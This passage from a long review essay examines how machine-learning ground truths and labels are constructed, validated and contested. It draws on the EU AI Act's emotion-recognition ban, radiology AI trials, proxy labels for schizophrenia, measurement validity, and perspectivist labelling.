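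A recital is a statement by legislators, not scientific evidence, but its three terms echo a review by psychologists, *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019), which used them to describe weaknesses in research on facial movements. People who feel the same emotion do not consistently make the same face (reliability). The same face can accompany different emotions, as when someone scowls in concentration (specificity). Researchers had not accounted well enough for culture and context (generalisability).

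These findings count against reading an emotion from a face alone. A defender of emotion recognition can accept them and reply, in the spirit of Picard's argument, that inference does not require certainty. Several weak signals, such as voice, posture and the situation, may together support a reasonable guess, much as several unreliable raters can produce a good label. The reply is fair if the system's errors are not all of one kind and developers have something trustworthy to test the guesses against.

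The doubts in the recital also differ from those of Boehner and colleagues. Better sensors and more varied training data could make a system more reliable, but they would not help if the person had no settled emotion to detect.

The ban is narrower than the recital's language might suggest. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* sets out its limits, drawing on the Commission's guidelines:

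- It covers only emotions inferred from biometric data, such as a face or voice. A system that infers emotions from written text is outside it.
- Noting that someone is smiling is allowed, but using the smile to infer that they are happy is not.
- Pain and fatigue do not count as emotions, so an employer may use a system that detects tired pilots.
- Hiring and admissions count as work and education.
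- The medical exception does not extend to general monitoring for stress or burnout.

The law firm CMS notes in *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices* that a call centre may therefore analyse its customers' voices for emotion. It may not do the same to its staff. Caso (2025) criticises this in *In the name of security (against science)*. If the scientific basis is as doubtful as the recital suggests, it is doubtful for customers too. The difference makes more sense as a judgement about power, since a customer can usually end a call more easily than an employee can resign.

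The ban was still in force in late 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act that summer and added bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. The online guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that the amendment rolled back nothing already in force. The amendment did delay the requirements for "high-risk" systems, which include emotion recognition outside work and education. Those requirements will apply from 2 December 2027, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026.

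### Where a classifier will be built anyway

Because the ban does not cover written text, it does not affect most of the labels that raters assign to comments and messages. Developers will continue to build classifiers for toxicity and distress, and the interactional view is harder to apply to these classifiers.

This view helps explain what raters may be missing. Whether comment B was an insult may depend on what happened next, for instance whether the person addressed laughed or left the conversation. The nine raters saw only the comment. Ninety more raters with the same text would show more precisely how outsiders read it, but they would not know how the exchange went. A developer could show raters the surrounding conversation, or ask the people who took part.

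Boehner and colleagues also suggest questions to settle before building anything, including who gets to decide what a person feels and which experiences a system leaves out. A team that takes these questions seriously might decide against a classifier or give it a smaller role.

Suppose a charity receives more messages than its counsellors can answer at once and wants to reach people in distress first. It could use a classifier to order the queue, then let the counsellor and the writer work out in conversation what the writer is feeling. Boehner and colleagues would use heart-rate data in a similar way, to prompt interpretation rather than to decide what someone feels.

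But someone the classifier wrongly places at the bottom of the queue may wait hours for that conversation. The charity needs to know how often this happens, which requires testing the classifier on messages that somebody has already labelled as urgent or not. The charity cannot work out whose labels to use, or which of two classifiers misses fewer people, by asking whether the system encourages reflection.

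## The view that every ground truth is constructed

Before the charity can test its classifier, somebody has to decide what counts as urgent, choose which old messages to use, and ask people to label them. Researchers in science and technology studies, who observe how scientists and engineers work, argue that people create a ground truth by making decisions like these. Different decisions would have produced different labels, and developers would have treated those as correct. Boehner and colleagues made a similar argument about emotion, but this one covers every target, including loan defaults and tumours.

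### Jaton on ground-truthing

Jaton calls the work of creating reference data ground-truthing. In *Assessing biases, relaxing moralism* (Jaton, 2021), it has three parts:

- problematization, or defining a problem that a computer can solve
- databasing, or collecting, cleaning and organising the data
- labelling, or defining the target answers and arranging for people to supply them.

One group that Jaton followed wanted an algorithm for saliency detection, which finds the parts of an image that attract attention. The group defined its problem only after criticising earlier research, reading papers in philosophy and cognitive science, and imagining industrial uses. Other teams work in a different order. A team that already has access to cheap raters, for example, may define its problem around what those raters can label.

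Even algorithms that learn without labels need them for testing. Jaton found this in four papers on such algorithms, all finalists for best paper at a 2019 computer vision conference. Two researchers who used an unsupervised method to find topics in Facebook data still had to choose the number of topics, decide how to clean the data, and interpret the results. Jaton describes such choices as "arbitrary (but justifiable)".

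Jaton does not see this dependence as a fault. The computer scientist Tom Mitchell argued in 1980 that a learning system without any bias could do little more than look up examples it had stored. Jaton concludes that an algorithm free of bias is a contradiction in terms, and that ground truths supply some of the bias it needs. This stretches Mitchell's term. He meant whatever makes a system prefer one generalisation over another when both fit the training examples, and the labels are part of those examples. But Jaton is right that a model needs a target from outside and that people have to set it.

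### What experts' labels leave out

Most studies of labelling have looked at paid online workers. Muller, Wolf and colleagues (2021), in *Designing Ground Truth and the Social Life of Labels*, studied teams that rely on subject experts. They derived three patterns from accounts of how the teams worked: principled, iterative and improvisational design.

The patterns differ in how much a team decides before it starts. The charity could take its definition of "urgent" from an established protocol and keep to it, revise the definition after each batch of messages, or invent a category when a message fits none of the existing ones. If the definition changes, two messages with the same label may have met different standards.

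In *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?*, Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf (2021) studied how experts' labels worked in use. Over 11 months in the radiology department of a large US hospital, they observed 31 meetings and conducted 22 interviews. The department's managers, most of them practising radiologists, were assessing five AI tools with impressive published results. One tool estimated a child's bone age from an X-ray of the hand and sorted the results into normal and abnormal. Its reported AUC, a measure of how well a tool separates two categories, was 0.989, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

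The managers tried all five tools on their own cases and were disappointed by each one. The brain tumour tool, for instance, included a large piece of scalp in its outline of a tumour.

Lebovitz and colleagues explain the results by distinguishing know-what, the conclusion an expert reaches, from know-how, the practices the expert uses to reach it. The labels recorded only conclusions. In one case, radiologists labelled mammograms without seeing the patients' earlier images, because the developers wanted people and software to work from the same information. Radiologists normally regard ignoring earlier images as malpractice. The breast ultrasound tool used two cropped images and none of the clinical information a doctor would consider.

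A model can be right without working like a radiologist, so missing know-how is not in itself a defect. But experts will probably produce worse labels when they have less information than usual. There may also have been other causes. For example, the brain tumour tool was trained on clean research images, and the hospital's images were messier.

The hospital had to construct labels for its trials too. For bone age, the managers averaged two radiologists' estimates. For a chest X-ray tool that moves urgent cases up the queue, they changed the label for an enlarged heart from "abnormal" to "normal", which changed how many patients the tool would prioritise. The mammogram tool's developers had used biopsy results as labels, but the hospital mostly compared the tool with one radiologist's opinion, so the tool may have been right where it and the radiologist disagreed.

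The managers still decided to continue with three of the tools. They thought even a flawed outline of a brain tumour would be better than their existing way of measuring one.

Other developers also use labels that they know are imperfect. *Groundwork for AI* (Jaton, 2023) examined a benchmark for personalised cancer treatment. According to Högberg and colleagues, people questioned the benchmark's accuracy but kept using it because no other worked for the task. Charlotte Högberg interviewed and observed developers of medical AI for *This ground truth is muddy anyway* (2025). These developers valued ground truths partly for the quality of the experts' judgements, but also for technical qualities that have little to do with medicine.

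### Labels as social categories

Radiologists at least share training and professional standards, whereas some commercial systems have targets that are much harder to define. For *Ground Truth Tracings (GTT)*, Kang (2023) interviewed people in the machine listening industry and examined a product that analyses a job applicant's voice to predict whether they will fit a team.

Kang traces, without mathematics, how people turn a quality into a number that a model can use. A company that wants to predict "fit" needs a score for it, perhaps from managers' ratings of current staff. It then has to assume that a person's voice contains evidence of that score. Kang concludes that predicting fit from voice is not a feasible use of machine learning, and offers a table for assessing other systems by whether a model can learn the target and what is at stake.

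Smart, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Discipline and Label*, argue that labelling is a form of social categorisation, in which raters sort people and what they say into categories that a society has made. They compare labelling with the computerised psychology experiments that spread from the 1970s. Those experiments gave everyone the same task and recorded responses precisely, but tasks such as clicking on red squares were not much like everyday activities such as cooking dinner or holding a conversation. Similarly, a rater who judges a comment without knowing where it came from is not reading it as people ordinarily would.

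The organisation that pays for the labels usually chooses the categories. For race and gender, it often uses the categories on official forms such as the census. Smart and colleagues consider these too simple to describe how people identify themselves or treat each other. The categories may also affect the people they describe. If a platform removed every comment that contained a reclaimed slur, some speakers would stop using the word.

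Miceli, Schuessler and Yang (2020) also asked who decides which category fits. For *Between Subjectivity and Imposition*, they did fieldwork at two labelling companies and conducted 24 interviews. Smart and colleagues cite this research for the observations that raters seldom get a chance to question their instructions and may guess which answers the client wants. Shared guesses would also raise inter-rater agreement.

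### Four construction sites

Högberg and colleagues make the broadest version of the argument in a position paper they presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. They describe four "construction sites" where people create ground truths.

| Source of the reference data | Example | A choice that shaped it |
|---|---|---|
| Direct measurement | A catalogue of fresh craters on Mars | A crater counted as fresh only if the researchers had images from before and after the impact |
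| Expert interpretation | Brain scans on which neurologists painted regions by hand | Which experts to ask |
| Agreement in a crowd | ImageNet, a photograph collection that about 49,000 online workers helped to label | How much agreement an image needed before the creators kept it |
| Synthetic data | Real lung scans to which researchers added artificial cancer nodules | What an artificial nodule should look like |

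The paper's clearest example of choice in constructing a ground truth comes from Mars, even though direct measurement seems to leave the least room for choice. One team trained a model to sort the planet's surface into 14 types of terrain, and it was 74% accurate. The team then assigned the same pixels to five broader classes and trained a new model, which was 92% accurate. Högberg and colleagues argue that nobody can say which ground truth is right without knowing its purpose. People choosing a landing site for a rover would have to decide how much accuracy they need and which types of terrain they must tell apart.

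Some of the improvement may have come from merging classes. If a model confuses two types of sand and a developer combines them, those mistakes no longer count, so the higher score is not evidence of a better model. If a rover could get stuck in only one of the two types, the model with 74% accuracy might be more useful.

Another example is a mushroom dataset from 1981, which researchers still use to test classifiers. Its labels came from a field guide that listed some mushrooms as edible, some as poisonous and some as unknown. The dataset put the unknown mushrooms in the poisonous class and did not record which ones they were. This was a sensible precaution for anyone deciding what to eat. But a model that classifies one of the unknown mushrooms as edible will be marked wrong, even though it may be right.

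### Situated reliability and documentation

Högberg and colleagues propose situated reliability, a concept rather than a score, which means that a ground truth is reliable only in a particular context. For instance, the mushroom labels are more reliable as warnings than as data on which mushrooms are poisonous.

A developer who does not know the context can badly overestimate a model. The position paper cites a study of public MRI data in which undocumented processing had made the task easier, and a model's performance dropped by 47% on newly collected data. *How to Build Less Biased Algorithms* (2024), a reply to Jaton in the magazine *Issues in Science and Technology*, argues more generally that measured accuracy depends on choices made for a particular test and does not objectively measure real-world performance.

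Zajac (2022) notes that choices made before labelling often become invisible, so nobody can inspect them if a problem appears later. Högberg and colleagues therefore recommend that machine learning researchers:

- acknowledge the decisions behind a ground truth
- build several ground truths for the same problem and compare the results
- develop a shared vocabulary for the limits of a dataset
- set a standard for stating which uses a dataset suits
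- teach students to examine how people made the data.

For documentation, they would extend *Datasheets for Datasets*, a set of questions that Gebru and colleagues published in 2021 about a dataset's purpose, collection and limitations. Dataset creators would also explain what other choices they could have made and how those might have changed the results. For the mushroom data, one extra column with the original three classes would have been enough.

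Jaton suggests a more unusual record, a "techno-moral graph". It would count the documented times a team stopped to consider alternatives while defining the problem, assembling the data or setting the labels. A project with a higher count would count as more moral. Jaton admits the idea is speculative and says the graph would mean nothing without the documents behind it. A team could also raise its count by recording trivial doubts while overlooking the choice that mattered most.

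### Four objections

One of the four objections the position paper answers is that datasets are not constructed, because they are the best available representations of natural facts. Högberg and colleagues reply that other choices would have led to a different ground truth. Their reply shows that people made choices, but a dataset can be constructed and still be the best representation available.

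Another objection is that an expert can act as an oracle, who is always right, or as a neutral sensor. Högberg and colleagues point out that experts disagree with each other and sometimes with their own earlier assessments, and that crowds vary too. This is a good answer to the oracle claim but a weaker one to the sensor claim, because an instrument can give slightly different readings and still be useful.

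A third objection is that more data, or more kinds of data, would solve the problem. Högberg and colleagues accept that this might improve performance across contexts but say it cannot remove the choices. The mushroom data supports them, because a million more mushrooms with the same two labels would not show which ones were originally unknown.

The last objection is that documenting all this takes too much work. They reply that the work is necessary, and that the effort should be weighed against the harm of overestimating a model and using it where it is unsuitable. They do not estimate either. Adding a single column takes little work, but getting a second set of labels from neurologists takes much more, so whether the effort is justified probably depends on the dataset.

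### Whether constructed means arbitrary

Some of these authors draw a stronger conclusion than their examples support. Jaton writes in *Issues in Science and Technology* that ground truths are "deliberately constructed" and, as such, "limited and arbitrary". Högberg and colleagues describe the process of making them as "contingent, and therefore subjective".

People constructed temperature scales too. They put the freezing point of water at 0 on the Celsius scale and 32 on the Fahrenheit scale, and could have picked other numbers. But choosing a scale does not let them choose how hot a bath is. The two scales also do not conflict, because anyone can convert a reading from one to the other. For example, 40°C is always 104°F.

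A ground truth is constructed if people made choices in producing it. It is arbitrary only if they had no good reason for those choices, and a label is false only if it does not fit the thing it describes. The creators of the mushroom dataset, for example, had a good reason to treat unknown mushrooms as poisonous, but some of the resulting labels may well be false.

Smart and colleagues go further and write that ground truth does not exist independently of the minds of developers and raters. This is true of the labels, and arguably of social categories such as race, but not of a malignant tumour, which can spread even if nobody has labelled it.

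In the hospital study, a biopsy could show whether a radiologist had read a mammogram correctly. For bone age and the edges of a brain tumour, radiologists had several accepted methods that gave different answers, and they were unlikely to get a further test that could show which was right. All of these labels are constructed, but evidence from outside the labelling process could reveal errors only in the mammogram labels.

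### Constructs with no independent check

Toxicity labels have no outside check, and no formula converts one group's labels into another's. Someone who knew how group X labelled comments B and C could not work out that everyone in group Y would call comment B toxic. The choices behind toxicity labels therefore matter more than the choices behind temperature measurements.

Högberg and colleagues' proposal to compare several ground truths is useful here. Suppose one model flags only comment A, and another flags comments A and B. The table shows how many of the three comments each model gets right under different ground truths. The second row assumes that each group would answer in the same proportions as before.

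| How the developer sets the labels | Comments with the label "toxic" | Model that flags A | Model that flags A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six raters from X, three from Y, majority vote | A | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Three raters from X, six from Y, majority vote | A and B | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Six raters from X, three from Y, "toxic" if at least three say so | A, B and C | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

Comment A is labelled toxic in every row. The label for comment B depends on both the panel and the voting rule, while the label for comment C depends only on the rule. A developer who tried only the first version would choose the model that flags comment A and would not learn that the other model does better in the other two versions.

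The comparison does not show which row to use, and a developer who documented all three perfectly would still have to choose. Knowing that people constructed each one does not help, because that is equally true of careful and careless labels. Kang's verdict on the hiring product needed a further argument for the same reason. Employee fit and bone age are both constructed, so to show that fit is a worse target, a critic needs evidence about whether the scores capture how well people work together and whether a voice can predict it.

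## The view that labels are measurements that need validation

Psychologists and survey researchers study constructs such as intelligence and political ideology, and have developed ways to check whether a test or questionnaire measures what it is meant to measure. Some computer scientists want developers to check labels in the same way. They regard a label such as "toxic" as a measurement, so they care more about whether it measures toxicity than about whether raters agree.

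### From construct to measurement

Jacobs and Wallach (2021) set out this position in *Measurement and Fairness*. One of their examples is socioeconomic status, a person's social and economic position relative to others, which a researcher has to infer from evidence such as income. Operationalisation means turning such a construct into a procedure that produces measurements.

Using income alone involves two assumptions. If s is a person's status, i is their actual income and î is the income on record, the researcher assumes that:

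s = i (status is the same thing as income)

î = i (the records contain no errors)

The first assumption fails for an artist with large savings and a small income, whose status is higher than their income suggests. The second failed in the UK's Universal Credit benefits system. According to Human Rights Watch, the system added up wages over a rolling one-month period, so someone paid £1,000 on 30 March and again on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month and lose benefits. More accurate income records would fix only the second problem.

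Averaging repeated measurements reduces only random error. If each reading from a ruler is a person's true height plus a random error, the average of many readings approaches the true height. But people tend to overstate their height on dating websites, men by more than women, so averaging thousands of these reports would give a precise but wrong answer. Similarly, adding more raters from group X would not show whether that group's reading of comment B is a good measure of toxicity.

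### Reliability and seven kinds of validity

A measure is reliable if similar inputs give similar results. Jacobs and Wallach focus on test-retest reliability, meaning that the result stays the same over time if the construct has not changed. They cite an experienced New York teacher whom a statistical model scored at 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. The teacher is unlikely to have improved that much, so the model was probably at fault.

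They leave out inter-rater agreement because they consider it less relevant to quantitative methods. But labels come from human raters, so developers need to check both whether raters agree with each other and whether each rater's answers stay consistent over time. To check consistency, they could show raters some of the same comments again a few weeks later. If a rater's answers change, the rater may have been careless or may have changed their mind about what is toxic.

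Validity concerns whether the results are meaningful and useful. Bathroom scales that always read two kilograms too high are reliable but not valid. *Undesirable Biases in NLP* (2022), a paper on measuring bias in language technology, explains that the distinction matters because researchers whose measure is unreliable may be able to keep their theory of the construct and look for better ways to measure its parts.

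Jacobs and Wallach treat validity as a matter of degree and divide it into seven kinds. The table shows how each kind applies to income as a measure of socioeconomic status, and most of the examples are Jacobs and Wallach's.

| Kind of validity | Question | Income as a measure of status |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Do the results look plausible? | Mostly. A chief executive scores higher than a barista. |
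| Content | Does the measure capture the whole construct, and only that? | No. It leaves out wealth, education and occupation. |
| Convergent | Do the results correlate with validated measures of the same construct? | Partly. Fuller measures include income, but also factors such as family size. |
| Discriminant | Do the results reflect other constructs more than they should? | They would if they matched gender perfectly, since status and gender are only somewhat related. |
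| Predictive | Do the results predict related things that are not part of the measure? | To some extent, such as what people buy. |
| Hypothesis | Do the results support accepted theories about the construct? | Mostly. People with low incomes tend to have worse health, but wealthy students are an exception. |
| Consequential | What happens when people use the results, and is it acceptable? | A bursary scheme based on income alone could pay wealthy students. |

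Face validity is subjective, so it needs support from other evidence. But results that look absurd are unlikely to pass the other tests.

Content validity covers both which parts a measure includes and how it combines them. For instance, a researcher who adds points for income to points for education assumes that a degree can make up for a fixed amount of income.

Convergent validity can give false reassurance if the other measure has the same fault. COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, counts a new arrest as a new crime. Its scores would probably correlate with those of other tools that do the same, although all of them would miss crimes that led to no arrest. Similarly, two toxicity models trained on majority labels could both classify comment B as harmless because they share the same fault.

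To assess predictive validity, developers would need to compare a model's scores with something outside the labelling process, such as whether people who receive high-scoring comments later leave the conversation. The usual test instead compares the model's answers with more labels of the same kind.

### Essentially contested constructs

People may disagree about what a construct means as well as how to measure it. Jacobs and Wallach call a construct essentially contested if it has several meanings, which depend on context and sometimes conflict. Their main example is fairness.

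In 2016 journalists reported that COMPAS wrongly rated Black defendants as high risk more often than white defendants. Northpointe, the company that made it, replied that Black and white defendants with a high-risk rating were equally likely to reoffend. Both statements can be true, because researchers later proved that when two groups reoffend at different rates, a system like COMPAS cannot equalise both the error rates and the likelihood that someone rated high risk reoffends. Jacobs and Wallach conclude that the two sides disagreed about what fairness requires, which is a question of values that mathematics cannot settle.

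Some research traditions require a construct to have a single agreed meaning before anyone can claim content validity. Jacobs and Wallach think this is impractical, since researchers often need to measure contested constructs. They ask researchers to state which meaning they are using.

The distinction helps interpret the disagreement over comment B. If both groups of raters take "toxic" to mean "hurtful to the person addressed", they disagree about whether the comment hurt that person, and a developer could ask the person addressed. But if group X means "against the site's rules" and group Y means "hurtful", the groups have answered different questions, and combining their votes measures neither rule-breaking nor hurtfulness.

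### Proxy labels

A proxy label records something convenient in place of what a developer wants to predict. Some US healthcare systems use models to choose patients for programmes that offer extra care. The models should find the people with the greatest needs, but many predict future costs instead. Obermeyer and colleagues examined one such model and found that only 18% of the patients it selected were Black. Patients with less access to care cost less even if they are just as ill, so accurate cost figures can still be poor labels for need.

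Research that predicts mental illness from social media relies heavily on proxies, because recruiting patients is slow and raises privacy concerns. *Methods in predictive techniques for mental health status on social media* (Chancellor and De Choudhury, 2020) reviewed 75 such studies. In 27 of them, people judged whether posts or accounts showed signs of a condition. Researchers also used membership of online communities or networks (25 studies), users' own statements about their health (17) and screening questionnaires (14). Only one study used diagnostic codes from medical records.

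Many studies combined two methods, but 33 accepted their initial proxy labels at face value. Chancellor and De Choudhury found that none of the papers discussed which method was appropriate for establishing construct validity. Studies in this field commonly report accuracy of 80% to 90%, which shows only how well their models reproduce the labels.

### Testing proxies on patients

Ernala, Birnbaum and colleagues (2019), in *Methodological Gaps in Predicting Mental Health States from Social Media*, tested three common proxies for schizophrenia:

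- following the Twitter account of a schizophrenia support organisation
- stating on Twitter that one has a diagnosis
- making a statement of this kind that two psychiatrists judged to be genuine after reading up to 20 surrounding posts.

For each proxy, they trained a model to distinguish these users from similar Twitter users who had not mentioned schizophrenia. The models used common words and phrases, along with measures of emotion, thought and writing style. They trained a fourth model on the social media archives of people with a clinical diagnosis and healthy volunteers.

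They first tested each model on the kind of data it was trained on. They then tested all four on the same 29 people, 20 patients and nine healthy volunteers, none of whom were in the training data. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Label used for training | People with the label / controls | AUC on similar data | AUC on the 29 people | Patients identified, of 20 | Healthy people wrongly flagged, of 9 |
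|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the account | 861 / 539 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 2 | 5 |
| States a diagnosis | 412 / 345 | 0.80 | 0.38 | 12 | 7 |
| States a diagnosis that psychiatrists accepted | 153 / 107 | 0.85 | 0.51 | 15 | 8 |
| Clinical diagnosis | 68 / 46 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 14 | 1 |

The model with the best score on its own data did worst on the clinical group, where it tended to rate healthy people as more likely to be ill than the patients. Calling all 29 people ill would have been right 69% of the time, more often than any of the three proxy models.

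The models' errors help to explain why. In the model based on followers, terms such as "mental health", "stigma" and "illness" counted towards schizophrenia. It flagged a healthy person who had joked that they were mentally ill for using a phone in day mode. It missed a patient who swore a lot, because swearing counted against the diagnosis. The model based on accepted statements missed a patient who posted mostly about travel and hobbies.

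Ernala and colleagues conclude that the proxy models had learned how people write when they talk openly about schizophrenia or seek support online, which the patients in the study seldom did. Followers of a support organisation also include carers, clinicians and campaigners, so following one was a poor label for schizophrenia to begin with.

The psychiatrists' checks seem to have improved the labels, but the psychiatrists did not have the person's medical history. Like the radiologists who labelled mammograms without earlier images, they had less information than they would have in a clinic.

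The size of the drop is uncertain, partly because the test had only 29 people, so a few different answers would change the results noticeably. The three proxy datasets came from Twitter, while 99% of the posts from patients and healthy volunteers came from Facebook. Ernala and colleagues found the language on the two sites similar enough to combine, but the patients' accounts were mostly private, and people may write differently for friends than for the public. The fourth model had the advantage of learning from the same mix of sites and the same kind of participant as the test.

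Some of the drop may therefore reflect differences between the sites or the people rather than poor construct validity. Ernala and colleagues report both kinds of problem. Even so, the study is good evidence that an AUC of 0.95 on proxy labels is a poor guide to whether a model can recognise patients.

### Self-reports, sensors and the people behind the data

Everyday states such as stress often have no clinical diagnosis, so researchers in passive sensing, who collect data from phones and wearable devices, often use self-reports as ground truth, as in emotion detection. *Critiquing Self-report Practices for Human Mental and Wellbeing Computing at Ubicomp* (2023) describes two studies that give reasons to doubt this practice. Gao and colleagues found that students' ratings of their own engagement did not always match physiological measurements. Das Swain and colleagues (2022) found that how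 well a model predicted mental wellbeing depended on how researchers had established the ground truth. For example, psychological features worked better when the target was self-report.

A team that tests sensors only against questionnaires could therefore choose the wrong data to collect. It may conclude that sensors are of little use for detecting stress, when they might do better at predicting a physical stress response. Neither target is automatically right, because a raised pulse may come from climbing stairs, and a person who feels anxious may not show it physically. An app that encourages people to talk about their worries probably needs self-reports, while a study of stress and heart disease may need both. *Critiquing Self-report Practices* says that researchers have made little progress towards a solution.

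The choice of target also depends on how researchers see the people they study. Chancellor, Baumer and De Choudhury (2019), in *Who is the “Human” in Human-Centered Machine Learning*, analysed the language of 55 papers on predicting mental health from social media. They identified five ways of describing the human, centred on disorders and patients, social media, science, data and machine learning, or the person. A single paper often used several of these.

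Chancellor and colleagues argue that this risks dehumanising people by making them both the subjects the research is meant to help and the objects it analyses. Their criticism covers some of their own work, since the 55 papers include research by two of the three researchers.

Changing terms can also hide an assumption about measurement. If a paper refers to the same people as "followers", then "positive examples" and finally "patients", readers may not notice that nobody checked whether the followers were ill.

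### Whose rating is the target

Even if everyone agrees on the construct, a text's label may come from its writer or its readers. *The Rating Game* (Borgholt, Simonsen and Hovy, 2015) compared the two using IMDb reviews whose writers had rated the film from 1 to 10. Five online raters read each review and tried to infer the writer's rating. Three trained raters did the same for 317 of the reviews.

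As a group, the readers were fairly accurate. Their average rating was within about one point of the author's in 80% of cases, but at least three points off in slightly more than 5%. Individuals were less accurate, and some online raters made the maximum possible error of nine points. The average ratings of the two groups of readers correlated more strongly with each other (0.94) than with the authors' ratings (about 0.85 for each group).

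Borgholt and colleagues then trained simple models on each kind of rating. The model for authors' ratings was wrong by 1.66 points on average, and the one for readers' ratings by 1.31. The researchers suggest that authors' ratings are not the best labels for models that analyse text.

Whether readers' ratings make better labels than authors' ratings depends on what the model is for. Readers based their ratings on the text alone, so their ratings are easier to predict with a model that sees only the text. That does not make them better measures of what the author thought of the film. There is some evidence that they help with this too, since a model trained on them predicted authors' ratings with an average error of 1.60, but the improvement is small.

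An error of three points may not matter much for film reviews. But the charity wants to answer urgent messages first, so its labels need to measure the writer's state, and raters who all think a message sounds calm may be wrong about the person who sent it. The charity could check its labels against what counsellors later learn from the writers.

### Evaluating generative AI

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, extend the approach to systems that generate text. They adapt a framework from political science with four levels, and use the example of measuring how much of a system's output demeans social groups:

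1. The background concept includes everything that people might mean by demeaning text.
2. The systematised concept is an explicit definition. It might list patterns to count, such as comparing a particular group to animals, objects or a disease.
3. The measurement instruments are the means of counting, including raters, guidelines, classifiers and aggregation rules.
4. The measurements are the resulting numbers.

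In their view, machine learning researchers often go straight from the first level to the third. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used tests for stereotypes in language models, give only a general definition of a stereotype. Online workers who helped create the tests had to decide for themselves whether, for example, a true generalisation about a group counts as a stereotype.

Separating the levels makes it easier for people without technical training to take part. People with disabilities would not need to understand the software to point out that the definition of demeaning text omits a common pattern, calling them "inspirational". An auditor might find a bug that leaves one of the patterns out of the total. The first mistake is in the definition and the second is in the instrument, so they need different corrections.

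Wallach and colleagues argue that validating a system against a labelled dataset, as developers may already do, covers only one narrow kind of validity. Abstract concepts have no universally accepted labels, and a widely used dataset may never have been properly validated. Wallach and colleagues accept that their approach will take a lot of work to adopt, and they recommend stronger evidence when the stakes are higher.

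*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) uses Jacobs and Wallach's categories to examine language models that grade the output of other models. Chew and colleagues also treat labels as measurements, separating labelling error into statistical components.

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?*, try to validate a measure without relying on human ratings. They tested how well 49 language models provide emotional support, using other language models as judges. Human raters agree too little about such conversations to serve as a standard, they argue. They offer three other kinds of evidence:

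- judges from different model families rank the models similarly
- the main findings hold when different judges are used
- the scores reproduce a known order of capability among models released up to 17 months apart.

Between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, the score for knowing when not to give advice fell by 2.44 points on a 10-point scale. The overall average hid most of this drop, because it covered nine qualities and fell by only 0.32. Telling the model to listen rather than solve the problem reversed the fall.

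But the first two kinds of evidence mostly show that the judges are consistent. Language models may agree because they share the same error about what good support is, just as tools that predict reoffending may agree because they all rely on arrests. The third kind shows that the scores correlate with general capability, which is not the same as supportiveness. On a set of real conversations, the correlation between the judges' scores and human ratings was only about 0.40. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence does not replace a trial with human raters. A study of whether users felt better supported would also help, since it would test predictive validity.

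### Whether there is anything to be valid about

Validity tests seem to presuppose that the construct exists. *Undesirable Biases in NLP* defines construct validity as the extent to which a measurement corresponds to its construct. Differences in IQ scores, for example, should correspond to differences in intelligence. If comments do not differ in how much toxicity they have, no toxicity measure can be valid in this sense. Critics of emotion recognition could make the same argument about a person who has not yet settled what they feel. Correlations between measures would not answer these objections, because two toxicity scores might agree only because both count swear words.

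Jacobs and Wallach's account suggests that researchers can validate a measurement without proving that the construct exists independently of people. They describe measurements of constructs such as socioeconomic status as pragmatic, meaning that people design them to capture particular aspects of something for a particular purpose. Income alone is a worse measure of socioeconomic status than income, wealth and education together, even though socioeconomic status is not an object inside a person. A researcher does need a clear definition of the construct, with consequences that others can check.

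The reply works if developers replace "toxic" with a more specific claim. "Most members of group Y would find this comment insulting" is either true or false, and developers can test it by asking more members of group Y. The reply is weaker if the definition stays vague, or if developers are measuring something that is still changing, such as an unsettled emotion.

Researchers also cannot use validation to choose between two clear definitions. The gold label for comment B, "not toxic", may be a valid measure of how most of a site's users would read the comment, if the panel resembles those users, but it fails as a measure of whether group Y would find it insulting. Jacobs and Wallach would consider consequential validity here, which concerns what happens when people use each measure. A platform that relied on the gold label would leave comment B up, so one that wants to protect group Y from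 insults has a reason to use the other definition.

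## The view that every rater's answer should be kept

A developer who cannot choose between two definitions of toxicity can postpone the choice by keeping all nine answers to comment B. Perspectivists recommend keeping every answer wherever careful people label the same item differently. They argue that a gold label discards useful information about the comment, the raters and the question, and that a model can learn from the full set of answers.

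### Seven myths about labelling

In *Truth Is a Lie*, an early and influential statement of this view, Aroyo and Welty (2015) listed seven common beliefs about labelling that they considered myths.

| Myth | Aroyo and Welty's objection |
|---|---|
| Each item has one correct interpretation | Many sentences have several reasonable readings |
| Disagreement is bad | It can show that a sentence or a list of options is unclear |
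| Detailed guidelines help | They produce agreement by forcing raters to make choices they may not believe in |
| One rater per item is enough | Some sentences have five or six popular readings |
| Experts give better labels | Non-experts did about as well on a medical task |
| All examples are equal | Unclear examples should count for less in training and testing |
| Labels stay valid for ever | Interpretations change over time |

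Their evidence came mainly from medical texts. Raters read a sentence with two highlighted terms and chose the relation it expressed between them, such as "treats", "causes" or "side effect". They could choose several relations, or answer "none" or "other".

One sentence described antibiotics as the first-line treatment for typhus, and every rater chose "treats". Raters disagreed about another, which said that antibiotics were scarce during the Second World War, so people used the insecticide DDT against the insects that carry typhus. A reader can infer that antibiotics treat typhus, since otherwise the shortage would not have mattered, but the sentence does not say so. A single label would hide this difference between the two sentences.

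To find out how many raters they needed, Aroyo and Welty collected 10, 20 and 30 answers for each of 30 sentences. The overall distribution of answers was much the same with 20 raters as with 30, but different with 10. In further experiments the distribution became stable at about 15 raters, although they expected this number to vary by subject. The most common answer across the 30 sentences was "other", so the list of relations suited these sentences poorly, which they could not have learned from one rater per sentence.

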